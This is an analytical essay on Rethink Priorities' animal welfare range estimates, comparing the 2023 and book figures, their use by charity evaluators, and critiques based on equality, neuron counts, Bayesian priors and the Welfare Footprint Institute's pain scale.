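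Bees seem to rank above salmon because of their higher sentience estimates, not because of the traits that indicate intensity. Dividing each species' median welfare range by its median probability of sentience gives 0.071 ÷ 0.422 = 0.17 for bees and 0.056 ÷ 0.327 = 0.17 for salmon. The check is rough because medians do not divide exactly, but the means are also close, at 0.32 for bees and 0.30 for salmon.

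If the project had used its chicken probabilities of sentience as the starting point for salmon, instead of its crab probabilities, the median estimate for salmon would be about 0.15, twice that for bees. The project also started with the crab probabilities for carp, which helps explain why carp rank so far below octopuses, though one commenter found that order believable because octopuses are so cognitively sophisticated.

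### What the team itself believed

Fischer described the figures as placeholders and advised against using them uncritically. His team stated its own views more broadly, assuming hedonism and that the animals are sentient:

- With a credence of 0.7, it thought that none of the four vertebrates has a welfare range more than double that of any other.
- With a credence of 0.65, it thought that humans and these vertebrates are within a factor of ten of one another.
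- With a credence of 0.6, it thought that all the invertebrates are within a factor of 100 of the vertebrates.

In the table, the pigs' median is nine times the salmon's. Dividing out the probabilities of sentience reduces this to a factor of about three, still more than the factor of two in the first judgement. The team suspects that fish score lower largely because scientists have studied them less. A commenter objected that more evidence should make an estimate more certain, not push it in a predictable direction. This objection has some merit when applied to the table, because if the team expects research to raise the salmon's score, it already has a reason to raise it. The team makes this correction informally in its broader judgements, but not in the published medians.

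These credences are also modest, since 0.65 leaves a 35% chance that some of these vertebrates have welfare ranges that differ from humans' by more than a factor of ten.

### The book's estimates

The revised estimates appear in "Some Tentative Welfare Range Estimates", a chapter of *Weighing Animal Welfare*. The book uses three models instead of the nine equally weighted ones. It gives 60% of the weight to a simple additive model, 30% to a neurophysiological model, and 10% to the Equality Model, which Fischer had left out in 2023.

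A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum listed the book's means for six species. The table sets them beside the 2023 figures.

| Species | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Book mean | Book mean ÷ 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.484 | 0.44 | 0.9 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.326 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.349 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0.190 | 0.27 | 1.4 |
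| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.073 | 1.7 |

From the 2023 estimates to the book's, the mean for shrimp rose by a factor of 1.4 and the mean for octopuses fell. The commenter found an almost ninefold rise for shrimp, and a rise for octopuses, because they compared the book's means with the 2023 medians.

The medians, however, changed a lot. The commenter noted that the book's medians are close to its means, so the median for shrimp must have risen from about 0.03 to near 0.27. In 2023, a minority of very high draws pulled the mean for shrimp far above the median. The book therefore changes little for analysts who were already using the 2023 means, but a lot for those who took the medians from the forum post.

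The book's figures must be adjusted for the probability of sentience. The Equality Model gives every sentient animal a welfare range of 1 and has a weight of 10%, so the mean for any animal that is certainly sentient would be at least 0.1. The mean for black soldier flies is 0.073, which is possible only if it is discounted for the chance that they aren't sentient.

The change of models probably explains most of the change in the estimates. Two of the 2023 models cubed the scores, which sharply reduced the figures for animals with few recorded traits, such as shrimp and flies. The book has no model that does this. It also omits the undiluted experience model, which had produced the highest draws, and this may be why the octopuses' mean fell. The Equality Model raises estimates. If black soldier flies kept their 2023 mean probability of sentience, 0.294, that model alone would contribute about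 0.03 of their 0.073. One forum reader suggested that the book also used higher probabilities of sentience for shrimp and flies.

The book covers fewer species and leaves out silkworms. Duffy explained on the forum that Fischer had considered adult insects the limit of what the models could handle, and had included juveniles such as silkworms only to see what the models implied.

*More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?* reports that Fischer has since said Rethink Priorities stands behind only what it published in the book. He was replying to a critic who had applied the project's estimates to much simpler organisms. Fischer also said that the team had abandoned some of its early ideas, and that people should rely on the orders of magnitude, not the precise numbers. The critic had not known this and asked whether Fischer had told the organisations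 using the forum figures.

### Who uses the figures?

In the cage-free example, the reform averts 0.332 × 0.25 = 0.083 DALYs per hen per year with the 2023 median, and 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 with the book's mean. Moving ten to twelve hens out of cages for a year would then do as much good as adding a year of healthy human life. With the earlier assumed welfare range of 0.1, it would take forty hens.

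Charity evaluators make similar calculations, some in suffering-adjusted days, which weight time spent suffering by its intensity. The 2023 figures have remained in use since the book appeared. The commenter who compared the two versions urged three analysts to switch to the book's figures and to stop using the silkworm estimate to value work on insect farms. One research group that advises donors considerably revised its comparisons between humans and animals after the 2023 estimates, but has kept them private. Economists are also looking for ways to include animals' welfare in cost-benefit analyses of public policy, which requires some rate for converting welfare between species.

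Faunalytics' *How Much Do Animals Feel?*, a guide for animal advocates, gives rounded versions of the 2023 figures. It puts crayfish and crabs at 5 to 15% of the human welfare range and carp and salmon at 5 to 10%. The crustacean figures match the 2023 means but the fish figures match the medians, which makes crustaceans appear to rank at least as high as fish. Using the same statistic for all four animals puts both fish above both crustaceans.

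Animal Ask's *Modelling the outcomes of animal welfare interventions* combines the welfare ranges with the Welfare Footprint Project's work on weighing the intensity of suffering against its duration. Animal Ask treats the result as a small part of its research process. A commenter on the 2023 post saw a problem with combining the two approaches. The Welfare Footprint Project defines excruciating pain as pain that takes up practically all of an animal's attention. The commenter argued that no animal in such pain could soften its feelings by thinking about them, as the undiluted experience model assumes cleverer animals do. The commenter proposed giving all species the same range and judging more carefully how severe each animal's pain is.

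Analysts who compare two species can go wrong by drawing their welfare ranges independently. A single simulation run can then take the shrimp's range from the undiluted experience model and the pig's from neuron counts. The shrimp's range could come out more than 200 times the pig's, which neither model implies. Independent draws overstate the uncertainty about a switch from chicken to pork. But the total harm of eating both depends on the sum of the two ranges, and a commenter on the Rethink Priorities post showed that independent draws understate the uncertainty about that total.

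Duffy suggested sorting each species' draws from lowest to highest and pairing them by rank, so that most pairs would come from the same model. The commenter replied that this treats the two ranges as almost perfectly correlated.

Some people have extended the estimates to animals the project didn't cover. *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?* fits a formula to the book's figures and applies it to ants, termites, mites and nematodes in the soil. It concludes that producing beef increases total animal welfare, because farmland holds fewer of these animals and their lives are probably bad. In response to such arguments, Fischer said his team never meant the models to apply to animals with an extremely low probability of sentience, though he had no precise cutoff.

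The critic asked why silkworms had qualified for the 2023 estimates when nematodes had not, given that their mean probabilities of sentience were 0.082 and 0.068. The medians, 0.039 and 0.004, are much further apart, and Duffy thought the true probability for nematodes was far closer to zero than 0.068. Leaving silkworms out of the book makes the project's position more consistent, but it also leaves no estimate for the larvae that insect farmers raise.

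## Would equality, neuron counts or intuition be a better guide?

By the project's 2023 median estimate of hens' welfare range, moving twelve hens out of cages for a year does as much good as adding a year of healthy human life. If hens had the same welfare range as humans, it would take four hens. If their range were proportional to their number of neurons, it would take about 1,700. Both alternatives have defenders, and other critics think our intuitions about animals deserve more weight than counts of animals' traits.

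### Equality

Tatjana Višak (2022) argues in *Capacity for Welfare Across Species* that a mouse can fare as well as a human. She accepts that species differ in their cognitive and emotional abilities but denies that these differences give some species more welfare to gain or lose. Kagan holds that humans can fare better because they can have friendships and achievements. Višak asks why a solitary animal should count as worse off than a social one just because it has no friends. Her claim is about welfare at a given time, so it concerns what the project calls the welfare range. She thinks longer-lived animals can have more welfare over a whole life.

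Much of Višak's case treats welfare as relative. On this view, an animal's welfare depends on the share it gets of the good available to it, so a hen and a human who each get their full share are both at 100%. Višak thinks animal welfare scientists talk about welfare this way. She also finds the idea in theories such as Peter Sandøe's, on which an animal's welfare is the degree to which its situation, as it sees it, matches its preferences.

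Fischer and Timmerman (2024), in a review of *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, reject both points. They argue that welfare scientists advise on how to keep animals, which requires comparisons within a species, so the way these scientists talk about welfare doesn't settle how to compare it between species. They also argue that Sandøe was describing how close an animal comes to its potential and took no position on how large that potential is.

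They also give a counterexample in which elderly Eileen has many strong preferences, all of them satisfied except a very mild wish that the Phoenix Suns win the basketball championship. A pill would replace all her preferences with a mild wish that the Suns lose, which will come true every year. If she has 1,000 preferences, the pill raises the share that are satisfied from 99.9% to 100%. The relative view implies that she should take it for her own good, although she would lose nearly everything she cares about.

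This is a strong objection to relative versions of preference theories. But the project assumes hedonism, so Višak's evolutionary argument, which is about pleasure and pain, matters more to its estimates. She argues that these feelings evolved to steer each animal towards actions that help it survive better than its other options would. All animals need to make such choices, so she thinks it would make no sense for one species' feelings to range only from mildly pleasant to mildly unpleasant while another's range between extremes. Adam Shriver's report for Rethink Priorities, *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, illustrates the idea with a beetle. At any moment, one of the beetle's options is the best for its fitness, just as one of a human's is. If feelings represent how good an option is relative to the others, the beetle's experiences could matter as much as the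 human's.

Fischer and Timmerman reply that evolution doesn't give all animals equally useful capacities. An owl has extraordinary vision, while a naked mole rat can barely tell light from dark, though both visual systems evolved because they were useful. Animals' capacities for pleasure and pain could differ in the same way. Chapter 3 of *Weighing Animal Welfare* also concludes that Višak's arguments fail.

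The function of feelings also doesn't determine their intensity, since an animal can rank its options correctly whether its feelings are mild or extreme. This undermines the argument that welfare ranges are equal, but it gives no reason to think they differ, and Fischer and Timmerman grant that equality could still be true. The book gives the Equality Model some weight, which reflects this uncertainty better than leaving the model out, as the project did in 2023.

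Equality also seems to have the unwelcome implication that climate change might increase total welfare by allowing more insects to exist, if insects are sentient and can fare as well as humans. Višak avoids this by arguing that we have no reason to create happy individuals, because existing is not better for them than not existing. Catia Faria (2024), in another review of *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, adds that most insects die young and painfully, so a larger population would probably mean more misery. These replies only concern the creation of insects, though. If equality is true, the worst pain of an existing sentient fly is still as bad as a person's worst pain.

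### Neuron counts

Weighting animals by their neurons gives far lower figures than the project's.

| Species | Neurons relative to a human's | 2023 median | Median ÷ neuron ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.00535 | 0.515 | about 100 |
| Chickens | 0.0024 | 0.332 | about 140 |
| Carp | 0.00016 | 0.089 | about 560 |

Several writers have proposed neuron counts as a rough proxy, including the philosopher William MacAskill and the blogger Scott Alexander. Researchers can count neurons, at least in principle, and the counts roughly match most people's sense of which animals matter more. Economists use income as a stand-in for human welfare for similar practical reasons.

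Shriver illustrates the method with a choice between raising the welfare of 10 humans by 2 points each and doing the same for 5,000 chickens. He assumes a human has 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, so he counts each chicken point as 0.002564 of a human point. He puts the chickens' total at 12.82, below the humans' 20, and concludes that the humans should come first. But on his figures the chickens' total is 5,000 × 2 × 0.002564 = 25.64, which would put the chickens first.

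One argument for using neuron counts is that animals with more neurons are more intelligent and that more intelligent animals matter more. Shriver doubts both claims. Elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, and how much information a brain can process also depends on how its neurons are connected, how far apart they are and how fast they can fire. Some of these factors favour small brains. Few people think a child's pain matters less because the child would score lower on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even make pain easier to bear, as the undiluted experience model assumes.

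Another argument is that more neurons produce more intense feelings. The evidence from humans is mixed. One study found that people with a thicker cortex in a certain region were more sensitive to heat and cold pain, but studies of chronic pain more often find reduced volume in regions associated with pain. In 2013, Wager and colleagues trained an algorithm to detect acute pain from brain scans with over 90% accuracy. It relied on areas where activity fell as well as those where it rose, so the pattern of activity mattered, not just the amount. This evidence counts against a simple link between neuron count and intensity of feeling in humans, but it is weaker evidence about pigs and carp because, as Shriver acknowledges, brains differ much more between species than within one.

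Shriver also imagines a small neural circuit in which a chain of five extra neurons replaces a direct connection. Each neuron in the chain always makes the next one fire, so the circuit does exactly what it did before with 62.5% more neurons. He finds it implausible that the extra neurons add any moral weight. The example shows that extra neurons needn't intensify a feeling, but a proxy only has to correlate with intensity. Real brains tend to eliminate redundant neurons, so the total could still be a fair guide to what a brain can do.

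A more modest argument is that every ability relevant to welfare needs some minimum number of neurons. But bees manage flexible learning and play with very few, so Rethink Priorities concludes that testing for the abilities themselves is better. A commenter who wanted figures for government cost-benefit analyses objected that scientists have run such tests on few species, whereas a neuron estimate exists for almost any animal. The reply was that, if one must use a single proxy, the encephalization quotient might be best. The quotient compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body, and it discounts many animals less steeply than neuron counts do.

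For farmed fish, even the neuron data are poor. *Neuron count-based measures may currently underweight suffering in farmed fish* reports that the most comprehensive survey of neuron counts included only two fish species, both weighing less than a gram. If a salmon has 100 million neurons, the ratio of its neuron count to a human's is about 0.0012, seven times the ratio used for carp.

The low figures also depend on assuming that welfare ranges rise in direct proportion to neuron counts. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post found that raising the neuron ratio to the power 0.188 comes close to the book's estimates. For chickens this gives 0.32, compared with the book's 0.40, while a square root would give 0.05. Another commenter replied that the fit is weak evidence about neurons in particular, because total brain size and the encephalization quotient had predicted survey answers about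 how much people value different animals about as well as neurons in the cortex. Without an argument for direct proportion, neuron counts may help to rank animals, but they can't show that a chicken's range is 0.0024 rather than 0.05 or 0.32. Shriver recommends using them as one input among several and thinks even using them alone would be better than giving animals no weight.

### Could one brain contain many minds?

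Some people reach the neuron-count result with a different argument. They suggest that a brain contains many conscious subsystems, each with its own pleasures and pains, and that larger brains contain more of these subsystems. The person can't report these experiences, so studies that rely on self-reports would miss them.

The argument works even if the hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose all subjects have equal welfare ranges, and there is a 99% chance that each brain contains one subject and a 1% chance that it contains one per million neurons. A human brain then contains 0.99 + 0.01 × 86,000 = 861 subjects in expectation, and a chicken's contains 0.99 + 0.01 × 220 = 3.2. The human therefore counts for about 270 times as much as the chicken.

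Shriver replies that other unlikely hypotheses with enormous stakes may push in the opposite direction and might cancel this one out. He adds that many arguments for conscious subsystems conflict with the usual practice in consciousness science, which relies on people's reports to tell conscious states from unconscious ones. Rethink Priorities was not convinced that organisms contain more subjects than they seem to, and it left the hypothesis out of its estimates. The hypothesis also concerns how many subjects a brain contains, not how intensely each can feel.

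A commenter on the neuron post defended neuron counts with a thought experiment. One robot prefers the dark and runs on 1,000 redundant servers, while another prefers the light and runs on one. The commenter thought it obvious that the lights should go off, because the first robot's experience occurs 1,000 times. But each server runs a complete copy of the robot, whereas a million neurons from a human brain are not a complete copy of anyone. The example supports counting duplicate minds, but it doesn't show that a brain contains them.

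### Intuition

Many people find it obvious that a chicken's welfare range is far below a third of a human's. *A Bayesian Adjustment to Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (Nuño Sempere, 2023) expresses this kind of reaction as a prior, a set of probabilities for an animal's value relative to a human's, assigned before seeing the project's results. Sempere then judged how likely those results would be if each value were correct, and updated the prior using Bayes' theorem. His prior favored low values for animals, so the adjustment lowered the project's estimates.

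An example with invented figures shows how much the prior matters. Suppose a chicken is worth either 0.3 or 0.001 of a human, and the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the lower value. If the project would be three times as likely to publish its result if 0.3 were correct than if 0.001 were, the odds become 9 to 3. The higher value then has a probability of 25%, and the chicken's expected worth is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.001 ≈ 0.076 of a human. With even prior odds, the same evidence would give about 0.225.

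Fischer replied that a prior like Sempere's measures how much we care about animals. It is little evidence of how intense their feelings are, which is what the project estimated under hedonism. He added that someone who cared little about other people could use the same method to keep valuing them little, whatever the evidence. Anyone whose prior allows this has to defend it or give it up.

Sempere answered that he had already said in the post that he was treating welfare ranges as relative values, as a shortcut. He had, but the shortcut affects the result, because Bayes' theorem can't combine a prior about an animal's value with evidence about the intensity of its feelings unless something connects the two. Fischer's comparison with other people is less convincing, because other humans have brains and behaviour much like our own. That similarity is a reason to expect similar feelings, and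 it is a weaker reason in the case of a carp.

Some evidence suggests that people's judgements about animals' value reflect how much they care about them. In the surveys that compared these judgements with brain measures, the correlations were about as strong when people rated how much they cared about an animal from 0 to 100 as when they said how many animals were worth one human. Shriver warns that such intuitions also favour humanlike traits, and he compares them to ranking animals by cuteness. Chapter 4 of *Weighing Animal Welfare* discusses how reliable intuitions are, covering the existing surveys and the thought experiments that people use to prompt these judgements.

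In "Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results", Fischer considers three popular theories of pleasure and pain and argues that each implies equal welfare ranges on some plausible set of assumptions. For example, if pain represents how serious a threat is to an animal's survival, a deadly threat could hurt a hen as much as a person. He concludes that a high estimate for chickens isn't a sign of a mistake, but not that welfare ranges are equal. This is a good answer to someone who dismisses the figures on sight, but it doesn't show that equality is likely.

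The project relies on intuition too, as one commenter objected, because someone had to judge which traits count as proxies. Giving some traits five times the weight of others was also a judgement. But a judgement that curiosity is relevant to the richness of an animal's emotions can draw on a theory of what emotions do, whereas a feeling that chickens can't matter that much may come from dislike of what would follow if they did.

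Fischer's reply to Sempere explains what a prior should be about, but not which prior to hold. In *Discussions of p(sentience) of small animals miss the point*, one participant argued that, without a theory of how neurons produce welfare, nobody should be confident that simpler brains have much smaller welfare ranges. Another agreed but saw no reason to be confident that the ranges are large enough for small animals' welfare to outweigh the welfare of more complex animals. Trait counts are weak evidence of intensity, so a reader who starts with a low prior about intensity itself can reasonably stay close to it.

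### The Welfare Footprint Institute's pain scale

The Welfare Footprint Institute measures animals' welfare as the time they spend at different intensities of pain and pleasure. It classifies pain as annoying, hurtful, disabling or excruciating. In its usual method, "excruciating" means the worst level for that species, so a shrimp's excruciating pain could be less intense than a human's. In 2026 the Institute introduced an AI tool for comparing species. The tool fixes the four categories at human levels and assesses how far up this scale an animal's worst pain could plausibly reach.

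The tool first checks whether the animal is plausibly sentient. It then reviews the evidence on the animal's behaviour, brain and evolution, and proposes a category or a range of categories. The procedure includes checking whether extreme pain would be useful enough to the animal to outweigh its biological drawbacks, considering whether an animal that can't regulate its feelings might suffer more intensely, and building the strongest case against the tool's conclusion.

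This is a fourth approach, but it can't supply the number needed for the project. The scale only ranks intensities, so it doesn't specify how many times worse disabling pain is than hurtful pain. In the comments on the neuron post, a critic objected that four categories can't cover differences that might span a factor of a trillion. Wladimir Alonso of the Institute replied that the scale isn't meant to measure ratios, and that finer categories would give false precision unless people could assign them reliably. An analyst would still need a ratio to convert a hen's relief into DALYs.

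The Institute's tool also reverses the project's burden of proof, because its default is a narrow range of feeling unless there is positive evidence for a wider one. The two methods could therefore give very different results for a little-studied animal from the same evidence. The Institute defends this default as biological parsimony, but says that decisions about how to treat animals may still call for more caution.

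Alonso's work also bears on Višak's evolutionary argument. He distinguishes the range of an animal's feelings from their resolution, or how finely the animal can tell one intensity from another. An animal with mild feelings but high resolution could still rank its options well enough to make good choices without extreme pain. This explains how an animal could manage with a narrow range, but it doesn't identify which animals have one. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *AI assisted tools* describes the tool's outputs as drafts for further investigation, not validated estimates, and recommends running a question several times because the answers can vary.
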